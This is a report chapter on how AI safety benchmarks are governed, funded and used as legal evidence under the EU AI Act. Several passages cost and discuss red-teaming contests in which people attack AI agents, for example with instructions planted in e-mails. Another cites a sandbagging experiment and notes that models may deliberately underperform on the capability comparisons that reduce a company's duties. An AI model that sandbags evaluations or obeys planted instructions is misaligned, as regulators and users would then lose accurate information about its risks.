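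China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance has its own benchmark, called AI Safety Benchmark. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs it with companies from the alliance and has published results since 2024. As at MLCommons, developers help shape the test, but a state institute is in charge. A separate body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has represented Chinese institutions in discussions with foreign institutes since 2025.

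### When several institutes run the same test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became its coordinator. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member.

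The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, whether its answers included information missing from a text it had been given, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method changed the results, as did how engineers had optimised the model to run faster.

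The second exercise tested whether safety rules hold in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. People and a language model both judged the replies. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the automated judge's agreement with people also varied by language.

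A judge that reads Telugu badly can make a model's safeguards in Telugu look weaker than they are. Only human readers of each language can tell poor judging apart from weak safeguards. The same problem will affect AILuminate's Chinese and Hindi versions.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests. The teams tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, and cared more about whether their methods agreed than about how the models scored. UK AISI lists nine participants, without the US, while Japan AISI counts ten countries in its announcement of the second and third reports.

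A hypothetical example shows the value of such exercises. Three institutes give the same agent the same 500 tasks. Each institute repeats its run several times and gets results within a percentage point of each other, but the first scores the agent at 40%, the second at 46% and the third at 52%. The choice of tasks cannot explain the spread. More likely, one institute allowed more steps per task, or another's tool sometimes returned an error that the agent could not recover from. If only the second institute had run the test, it would have reported 46% with a margin of about a point, and nobody would have known that a different but equally reasonable set-up could change the score by six points.

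Shared software such as Inspect removes some of the differences between institutes' test setups. It can also hide mistakes, because institutes that use the same faulty scorer will agree on the same wrong results. A good compromise is for all teams to run the test once with identical code, to confirm that they get the same number, and then for each team to set it up independently. The first run finds installation errors, and the second shows how much the result depends on choices that the written procedure left open.

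### Who decides and who votes

| Form | Who decides what to test | Who may see the tests | Influence of tested companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | An open working group, by consensus | Anyone for the sample; MLCommons for the official prompts | Their staff take part in the consensus |
| Single government institute | The institute | The institute and its partners, unless it publishes them | No vote, but they control access to unreleased models |
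| Institute with a company, as for DualChem | The two partners | The two partners | No vote unless they are the partner, though some may be its customers or owners |
| International network | The member governments' institutes | The participants; many of the tasks come from public benchmarks | No vote |

A company without a vote can still refuse access or, like the three on MLCommons' list, keep its result out of the table. Having a vote may give it less reason to do either, because it will have already accepted the definitions. This is an advantage of MLCommons' approach, although NVIDIA's absence shows that a company that takes part in the work may still not take the test.

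Government institutes are freer than consortia such as MLCommons to test for things that developers would rather leave out. They are also exposed to politics. The American centre has had three names since 2023, and its priorities may change when it is renamed. MLCommons does not depend on any one government, but it would struggle to publish a grade that most of its large members considered unfair.

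An organiser can use company expertise and limit the conflict of interest by dividing decisions between company staff and independent people. Company staff can help define the hazards and the scoring rule, provided the group fixes both before anyone sees a result. People with no stake in the tested models should choose the hidden prompts, audit the judges and rule on complaints about grades.

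## Paying for benchmarks and competitions

A benchmark's funders usually decide its subject, its deadline and who may work on it before anyone writes a test item. Support comes from research grants, public contracts, philanthropy, membership fees, sponsorship by companies whose systems are tested, and donated computing time or model access. Most programmes combine several of these.

### A grant written for industry

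In April 2026 Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, opened a call worth at least £4.5 million for benchmark datasets in health and advanced materials. Under the rules in Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a project must cost between £500,000 and £750,000 and last six to twelve months. Universities can take part but not lead, and at least one small or medium-sized firm in the consortium must claim part of the grant. The agency warns applicants that their chance of success could be about 10%.

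The grant covers up to 70% of a small firm's costs, 60% of a medium-sized firm's and 50% of a large one's. If two small firms do £480,000 of the work on a £600,000 project and a university does the rest, the firms can receive at most £336,000 and have to find the other £144,000 themselves. They need to earn that back, and Innovate UK rejects proposals that don't estimate the size of the market or don't produce intellectual property that the firms can defend. A security benchmark would fit these rules badly even if the call covered the subject, because it's harder to see who would buy a test of whether an e-mail assistant obeys strangers than who would buy data on drug discovery.

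Each project must publish an open benchmark and build a larger dataset, which the partners can license for training AI models. The benchmark is a representative subset of that dataset, so a developer that licenses the dataset can train on material that closely resembles the test, even if the partners remove the test items. Licensing the data may help pay for the benchmark, but it could also make the scores less informative.

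### Pooled public and company money

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total for the first 60 projects at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropies, and Canadian and Australian government bodies among the backers. The average is £450,000 per project, though some of this may not be cash. DIGIT reported up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as the computing suppliers.

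Credits let researchers run many more experiments but can't cover salaries. They may also steer researchers towards the donor's models, because researchers would have to pay cash to test a rival's.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence how the fund selects projects and only increases the number it can support. This is plausible because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals. But a fund that hopes for a second donation may still hesitate to support work that would embarrass the donor.

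Very little of this money may go to benchmarks. The three projects that UK AISI describes at length concern a new kind of AI system, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training methods. An organiser who needs money for a contest may do better with the institute's smaller Challenge Fund. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the fund offers universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000, but normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its milestones. A university can usually wait for the money, but a small non-profit with prizes and a cloud bill to pay may not be able to. The institute sometimes allows one payment in advance.

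### A donation behind a public contract

Philanthropy can also fund work that a government has already commissioned. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave FAR.AI $500,000 for the evaluations it is developing for the AI Office's consortium on harmful manipulation. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), $400,000 came from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and $100,000 from its community of donors. The AI Office's contract for this risk is worth €1.2 million, so the donation equals more than a third of the public budget.

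Founders Pledge gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force on manipulation, and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of test results in a common format. It argues that the AI Office and its British and American counterparts need outside expertise to do their basic jobs, and that FAR.AI needed money before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Donors can provide such help quickly, but a regulator can't count on donations when it plans its work. This money came because a private charity thought manipulation deserved more attention.

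### Company money through a fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and philanthropic donors. An independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, kept the companies at a distance from the researchers, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

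The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now administers grants for research on its own members' products. In December 2025 it named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions a rigorous review but does not name the reviewers.

Three of the recipients, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, also work on the AI Office's contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. They are helping a regulator assess models from companies that have paid for some of their other research. This doesn't show that their work is biased, but the Forum could reduce doubts about it by having an outside panel choose the projects and by publishing the panel members' names.

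The table compares what each funding source tends to pay for and leave out. Only membership fees, the source most closely associated with bodies such as MLCommons, are designed to recur every year.

| Source | What it readily pays for | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | New methods and first versions of datasets | Upkeep after the project ends |
| Public contract | Tests that the buyer has specified | Publication and checks by outsiders |
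| Philanthropy | Urgent gaps that the donor cares about | Commitments of many years |
| Membership fees | Permanent staff and regular updates | Tests that many members oppose |
| Sponsorship by tested companies | Prizes and access to the newest models | Questions that could embarrass several sponsors |
| Gift of computing or model access | Large numbers of runs | Salaries, and comparisons with rivals' models |

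### What a mid-sized contest costs

A contest can attract many entrants with little prize money. *Fake or Real* (2025) describes a text-detection contest with $900 in prizes that had 250 teams after 20 days, perhaps partly because it offered winners co-authorship of a paper. Another 34 teams entered a bargaining contest for AI agents, in which the best six competed for $2,000. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) explains that the organisers restricted teams to two inexpensive Gemini models to control the cost of thousands of games. Agents built on stronger models may behave differently.

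Red teaming takes more preparation. The budget below is for a hypothetical contest in which 300 people attack ten models in 25 scenarios over four weeks, making 500 attempts each. All quantities and prices are assumed except the price per token, which comes from a published source. Providers charge for each token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
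| Prizes | More than the $40,000 in Gray Swan's second contest | $60,000 |
| Model queries | 150,000 attempts at 20,000 tokens each, plus 50% for trials and reruns, at $5,940 per billion tokens | $27,000 |
| Judging | 6,000 human checks of five minutes and 100 hours of appeals, at $60 an hour, plus $3,000 for automated judges | $39,000 |
| Staff | 24 person-months at $10,000, including taxes and overheads | $240,000 |
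| Platform | Hosting, simulated tools and an outside test of the isolation | $40,000 |
| Legal review | 80 hours at $400 | $32,000 |
| Total | | $438,000 |

Prizes make up 14% of the total and staff 55%. The token price comes from Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*. They compare it with $119 for their own company's model, so they have a reason to pick an expensive comparison. Even if tokens cost twice as much, queries would cost less than the prizes.

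The number of human checks is based on Gray Swan's second contest, where participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging and about an eighth of those submissions succeeded. At these rates, the hypothetical contest would produce some 4,700 successes to check, leaving 1,300 checks for a sample of the rejected attempts.

The staff estimate may well be too low. Contracts Finder (2024), a UK government register, lists a £440,000 contract with "Grey Swan Security" for four months of work, including building benchmark scenarios for agents. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, this is about $590,000, more than the total cost of the invented contest. Contracts Finder also lists about three months of red teaming with human experts at £160,750. According to a later notice on Find Tender, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, the original value was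 below Find Tender's threshold, which suggests that the contract later grew. A reserve would help organisers cover similar increases.

Query costs grow with every attempt, while staff costs grow much more slowly. Under the same assumptions, the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's 2025 contest would have cost about $321,000, nearly twice its $171,800 in prizes. Free model access is therefore useful but not essential for a contest with 150,000 attempts, while a contest ten times as large may not be possible without it.

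### When the tested companies pay

Sponsors can influence a contest by helping to design its scenarios, even if the organisers hide the models' names from participants. A company that helps to write a scenario knows what its model will face. For Gray Swan's second contest, Dziemian and colleagues designed the scenarios with UK AISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta.

The results don't obviously favour these partners. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier was the second most vulnerable model when the organisers reran the collected attacks. Grok 4 came close behind the Claude models, although the organisers don't name its developer, xAI, among their partners. This is somewhat reassuring about that contest, but too few companies took part to rule out a small advantage for partners.

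Tested companies could also influence how results are published. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 work for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, and one of the senior authors, Gray Swan's Zico Kolter, is also on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer. Co-authors normally approve a paper before it appears, so a tested company's staff could ask for softer wording about their own model. There is no sign that anyone did, and the paper gives every model's name and success rate.

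A right to withdraw a result would do more damage than a change of wording. Suppose attackers succeed against ten models at rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, an average of 5.5%. If the three companies with the worst results can withdraw them, the published average falls to 4%, and readers never learn which products to avoid. Organisers and sponsors should agree before the contest that no model can be withdrawn once attacks have begun. Sponsors can have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to correct factual errors and ask the organisers to remove working attacks. The organisers then publish even if the sponsors are unhappy with the results.

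Sponsors may also get attack data that other developers don't, as Gray Swan's partner companies did. A developer outside the partnership must prepare for the next round without that data, so its product may look worse partly because it didn't join. Organisers can avoid this by giving every tested developer the attacks on its own models on the same day, whether or not it paid.

Organisers still have good reasons to accept company support. They can't test an unreleased model without its developer's consent, and some providers forbid benchmarking of released ones. Developers also have reason to want weaknesses found before criminals find them. OpenAI says that AI companies have no special advantage in many kinds of research, and that independent teams can test assumptions the companies may not question. If organisers refused all company support, they would probably test older models, with fewer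 attackers, and learn less about the products people use.

But the need for access doesn't justify giving companies control over the results. In the 2025 contest, British and American government institutes coordinated the judging, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, so the companies that paid did not also decide which attacks counted. Organisers of smaller contests can go further by asking companies only for access. In the invented budget, prizes and queries together cost $87,000, a fifth of the total, and an organiser with a grant for the rest could plausibly raise that sum elsewhere.

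### After the money ends

Funding can stop, sometimes with little warning, while people are still using a benchmark. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Projects under the benchmark call must end by 31 August 2027, and Innovate UK can withdraw its funding without notice if the government changes its mind.

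Computing is a small part of the cost of upkeep. Running a new model three times on 1,500 stored attacks uses 90 million tokens under the earlier assumptions, or about $535. Staff cost far more, because somebody has to fix the software, correct labels and answer questions. The attacks also go out of date and need replacing. A half-time maintainer might cost $60,000 a year and hosting $12,000. A yearly contest half the size of the original, to supply new attacks, would add $219,000. Three years of upkeep would then cost $873,000, about twice as much as the first contest. With a new contest every quarter, the frequency Dziemian and colleagues are aiming for, upkeep would cost $948,000 a year.

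Few grants for building a benchmark include sums like these. A longer public contract, such as the £5 million one listed on Find a Tender for research and evaluations to support UK AISI, might cover upkeep, but only if the buyer explicitly asked for it. Organisers can also charge developers for each test, though they then depend on money from the companies they are grading. If they can't fund upkeep in any of these ways, they can set an end date at launch and stop issuing official scores then, so that developers can't keep advertising their success against attacks that nobody uses any more.

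## Turning benchmarks into standards and legal evidence

Researchers who find an error in their benchmark can publish a correction, but a regulator who has used it to fine a company must defend the result to the company's lawyers. The lawyers will ask who ran the test, how large the error could be and why the limit is where it is, and few benchmarks come with good answers to all three questions.

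### From a research score to legal evidence

Suppose a regulator wants to rely on the e-mail benchmark with its 100 planted instructions. That takes six steps, though not always in this order.

1. Make the procedure repeatable. A stranger with the written instructions should get the same result, so they must fix the model version, the number of attempts and the scoring program.
2. State the uncertainty, including the judge's errors as well as sampling error.
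3. Agree on a threshold, such as an attack success rate below 5%.
4. Find an independent operator to run the test and keep the hidden messages.
5. Have a standards body adopt the procedure, so that it has a version number and a formal process for changes.
6. Have a legislator or regulator cite the standard, so that following it has a legal effect.

Most benchmarks have no agreed threshold, and many haven't taken the earlier step of stating their uncertainty. AILuminate has gone further than most, with published cut-offs and an operator that keeps the official prompts, but its grades carry no consequences under the AI Act.

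A legal threshold has to take account of the uncertainty in test results. Suppose a law requires an attack success rate below 5%, and the test consists of 100 independent attacks. A company that must prove with 95% confidence that its product meets the limit can do so only if at most 1 attack succeeds. A regulator who must prove with the same confidence that the product breaks the limit needs at least 10 successful attacks. If between 2 and 9 attacks succeed, whoever has the burden of proof loses. With 1,000 attacks, this undecided range shrinks to about 4–6%. Legislators who set a threshold therefore need to decide who has to prove what, and organisers need to know this before they choose the size of the test.

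### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These include systems for certain uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) analyse what this requirement could mean in practice, and explain that "accuracy" here means the system's ability to do its intended task, rather than the statistical measure of that name.

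Article 15(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Under Recital 74, the Commission should also work with international partners and with authorities in benchmarking and metrology, the science of measurement. National laboratories such as France's LNE specialise in metrology.

The recital also refers to EU law on weighing instruments. An inspector can put a known kilogram on a shop's scale and check whether the reading is within the permitted error. Robustness has no equivalent reference, because the result of a test depends on how skilled and persistent the attacker is. A metrology laboratory can still help calibrate judges, repeat tests and calculate uncertainty, which many AI benchmarks do badly.

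The duty to "encourage" is weak because it has no deadline and doesn't oblige anyone to produce a benchmark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not find out whether anyone was developing such benchmarks for the Commission, or what form they would take.

For now, benchmark scores enter the process mainly through companies' own paperwork. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must list the metrics it used, justify them, and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. Most providers may then assess their own conformity. A benchmark that is well documented and fits the product can make the metrics easier to justify, even if no standard mentions it.

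The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, gave providers and standards bodies more time. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Standards cover the procedure and leave out the threshold

The AI Act relies mainly on harmonised standards to fill in the technical detail. Companies don't have to follow them, but those that do get a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards in a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

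The draft most relevant to benchmarks is prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness. In January 2026 the committee's public register still listed it as being drafted. The standard is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. JTC 21 is also preparing two technical reports on accuracy, one for computer vision and one for natural language.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that any of these documents will establish what level of performance is good enough, because European standards committees usually avoid hard value questions, the uses of AI are very diverse, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates. Existing international standards on software testing and machine learning also concentrate on procedure and give little advice on acceptable performance. The same is true of ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI-based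 systems that ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published in 2020.

Recent guidance for evaluators also deals with how to test. NIST's 2026 guidance covers automated benchmark evaluations, but NIST isn't a regulator, so the guidance is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published a best-practice document for third-party evaluation in July. A benchmark can therefore become part of a standard without an agreed threshold, leaving the regulator with a reliable score but no rule for how to act on it.

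US state laws on independent audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, increase the demand for written benchmark procedures, because auditors need something to audit against. Audits will probably start by checking whether a developer followed the procedure and reported all the results, since that is fairly easy, while certifying that a model is safe is much harder. A benchmark with clear instructions, complete logs and a version number will therefore be more useful to an auditor than one that only has a well-known leaderboard.

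### What developers of the most powerful models must do

Different rules apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires their providers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to attack their own models and document the results. The Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score.

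Until a harmonised standard for these duties exists, providers may rely on a code of practice. The standards the Commission has requested from CEN and CENELEC concern high-risk systems, so the code could serve in place of a standard for some time. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Following its commitments is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the chapter gives companies less certainty than a harmonised standard would.

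Under the code, companies run lighter tests at set points during a model's development. These can be automated benchmarks and need not meet the code's full quality requirements. Before release, companies carry out a full risk assessment, and its evaluations have to meet three conditions:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. Companies can show it with large enough samples, statistical tests and precautions against contamination.
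- External validity means that the result is informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Companies can document how the test differs from real use.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get the same result with the same data, code and conditions. One way to show it is to give the AI Office secure access to these materials.

Companies must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. The code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. A standard leaderboard score will rarely be enough on its own, because the usual set-up may understate what a model can do with better tools and instructions.

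In one case, though, a benchmark score can directly reduce a company's duties. The code has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the company has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on benchmarks of general capability and of the relevant dangerous capability, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The company must also have no other reason to expect more risk. It then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk.

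This reverses the usual incentive, because the company benefits from a low score. The sandbagging experiment showed that a developer could produce a low score on purpose. Under the code, companies should guard against models that underperform and leave a wide safety margin in the comparison, but they run the comparison themselves. An outside organisation would provide a useful check by rerunning these benchmarks and trying hard to raise the scores.

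### When the AI Office runs the test

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, it may do so if a company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the European AI Board. The Commission can request access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

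The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the practical rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law. The Commission may request access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the company's own employees have, whereas outside evaluators have often had much less.

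The Commission may also require a company to switch off logs that would record the test. This lets the Commission reuse its questions with less risk that they end up in training data. MLCommons could not solve this problem for AILuminate, whose hidden prompts passed through the developers' computers.

When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such links. The company under investigation can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

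External evaluators that companies hire under the code need separate requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the AI Office was still asking for advice on their independence and qualifications in June, less than two months before its enforcement powers began.

If an evaluation leads towards a fine, other people will examine the benchmark. The company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. A limited number of the company's outside lawyers and technical experts may normally see the documents without redactions if they keep them confidential. The Commission's internal documents are exempt, and it can withhold others in exceptional cases. It is unclear how these rules apply to hidden test questions, but anyone who builds a private benchmark for the AI Office should keep a reserve of unused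 questions in case the company's experts see the rest.

Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the company has broken the law. A benchmark result could contribute to such a finding before anyone has had time for a full evaluation, so it's especially important to know the benchmark's error rate in advance.

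### What existing safety benchmarks cover

Whether this works depends on the available tests. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre used a pool of outside experts to study how to apply the rules on general-purpose models. One of the six resulting studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), reviews tests for the four risks that the code requires every company to assess.

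| Risk | State of the benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Fairly mature | Meta's CyberSecEval, a set of tests based on industry lists of weaknesses and attack methods |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Several efforts under way | Tests of whether a model could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | OpenAI's make-me-pay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money |
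| Loss of control | Early | METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time |

Vanschoren cites a survey that lists 144 safety evaluations, on subjects from social bias to flattery. But many cover one narrow behaviour, and many use questions written by a language model, which can be unreliable. Researchers have paid more attention to offensive or biased content than to security and misuse risks in code. AI companies have their own safety frameworks, but they share no common standard.

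Some of the examples are also only loosely related to the risk. An agent that can work alone for many hours may be harder to control, but METR's measure of ability doesn't show whether the agent would resist being switched off. A model's success at persuading another AI to pay is weak evidence of whether it could persuade a person. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, but some of those failures are probably false alarms from its cautious judges.

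Vanschoren makes five recommendations:

1. Classify a model as a systemic risk on the basis of two kinds of evidence, its general capability and its tendency to cause specific harms.
2. Pay for more safety benchmarks that cover the four risks.
3. Test in tiers, with cheap tests for every model and expensive ones only for models that are very capable or meant for high-risk uses.
4. Standardise the procedures for running benchmarks.
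5. Set up an expert group to update or retire benchmarks. He suggests a review every six months.

The case for using safety benchmarks as well as capability scores is that a model can be unremarkable in general but good at something dangerous. Tiered testing can still miss some such models because its first tier measures only general capability, manipulation and loss of control. A model with mediocre general scores but unusual skill in biology or hacking could pass that tier and never face the test designed for that skill, unless somebody has already identified its intended use as high-risk. Adding a short test for each of the four risks to the first tier would reduce this gap at moderate cost. The first tier also depends on cheap tests for manipulation and loss of control, the two areas where Vanschoren considers benchmarks least developed.

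He worked from the third draft of the code, so some details have changed. His main conclusion probably still holds, because he recommends benchmarks only alongside red teaming, studies with human participants and monitoring after release.

### How much testing is proportionate

A regulator can't demand every possible test, because EU law requires public measures to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026) applies this principle to AI by turning the three steps of the legal proportionality test into practical questions. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) lists nine authors from the AI Office and two from the centre, all writing in a personal capacity.

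- Suitability: does the evaluation provide enough information about a specific risk?
- Necessity: is there a less burdensome or less intrusive evaluation that provides comparable information?
- Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model could help a beginner carry out dangerous laboratory work. A general biology quiz would fail the suitability step because it reveals little about practical help. If two specialised benchmarks are equally informative but only one requires access to the model's weights, the office should choose the other. A study with hundreds of human participants would be more informative than either, but it passes the balancing step only if the risk is serious enough and the result could change what the office does.

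More testing also brings diminishing returns. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test items, so the last halving accounts for three quarters of all the items used. At some point it's better to spend the money on a different kind of test, especially if the main doubt is whether the current one measures the right thing.

The *Science* paper calls on researchers to document how informative and how burdensome their evaluations are compared with the alternatives. Few benchmark papers do this. Organisers can easily record staff hours, computing costs and the access they needed. Information is harder to measure because there is no agreed unit for comparing a test that produces a percentage with one that produces a list of newly discovered failures. Companies will be able to document a test's burden more easily than regulators can document its value, which could push proportionality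 decisions towards less burdensome tests.

### Should the law set a fixed threshold?

A fixed threshold, unlike a word such as "appropriate", lets a company know before release whether its product is acceptable, makes two authorities more likely to treat the same product alike, and lets a court check the decision without becoming an expert on AI.

Tuning products to the test, as the DeepTrust team did to stay under the malware contest's limit on false alarms, does little harm if the limit is well chosen and the test items are hidden. A product that just meets the limit on unseen items still complies with the law. Tuning does harm when companies can train on the test items themselves. A regulator can prevent this by publishing the limit but keeping the items secret and replacing them regularly. Each new set has to be about as hard as the last, or the same limit becomes easier or harder to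 meet.

A harder objection to answer is that choosing a metric is partly a value judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of apps that look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose two invented detectors screen the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom have melanoma.

| Detector | Melanomas missed | Healthy people wrongly flagged | Correct results overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,980 | 80.1% |
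| B | 30 | 495 | 94.8% |

Detector B is better if the law sets a threshold for the share of correct results. But that metric gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary visit to the doctor. Detector A misses 20 fewer melanomas but raises 1,485 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is at least 75 times as bad as a false alarm. More data would make these figures more precise but would not determine how to weigh the two errors.

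The acceptable level of performance also depends on how people use the system. A detector that replaces a dermatologist should perform better than the dermatologist, but one that supports a family doctor might be useful at a lower level. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across all the uses the AI Act covers. They want providers to document their reasons for each choice so that auditors and authorities can challenge them.

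The argument against a single number for every high-risk system is right, but it is weaker against a threshold for one well-defined use. Leaving the threshold open passes the value judgement to the provider, which usually also assesses its own conformity and earns more if the product reaches the market. Documentation helps only if an authority has enough skilled staff to read it and challenge the provider's judgement.

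A regulator can also use a threshold to decide which models need closer examination. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a rule of this kind for identifying the most capable models. If $b_k$ is a model's score on benchmark $k$ and $w_k$ the weight of that benchmark, the model crosses the line when

$$\sum_k w_k b_k \ge T.$$

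A statistical method sets the weights from the pattern of scores across many models. The enforcement authority sets the threshold $T$ by reference to an existing model, considering law, policy and risk. This leaves the most obvious value judgement to a public body, although the choice of benchmarks and the weighting method also affect the outcome. Mistakes do less harm than they would with a pass mark, because a model that crosses the threshold by accident faces more tests rather than a ban. The expert group would revise the method every six months, so companies would have some certainty, but only until the next revision.

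Benchmark organisers can support either approach by publishing each type of error separately, with its uncertainty, instead of a single combined score. A regulator can then apply its own weights and limits, and change them later without repeating the test.
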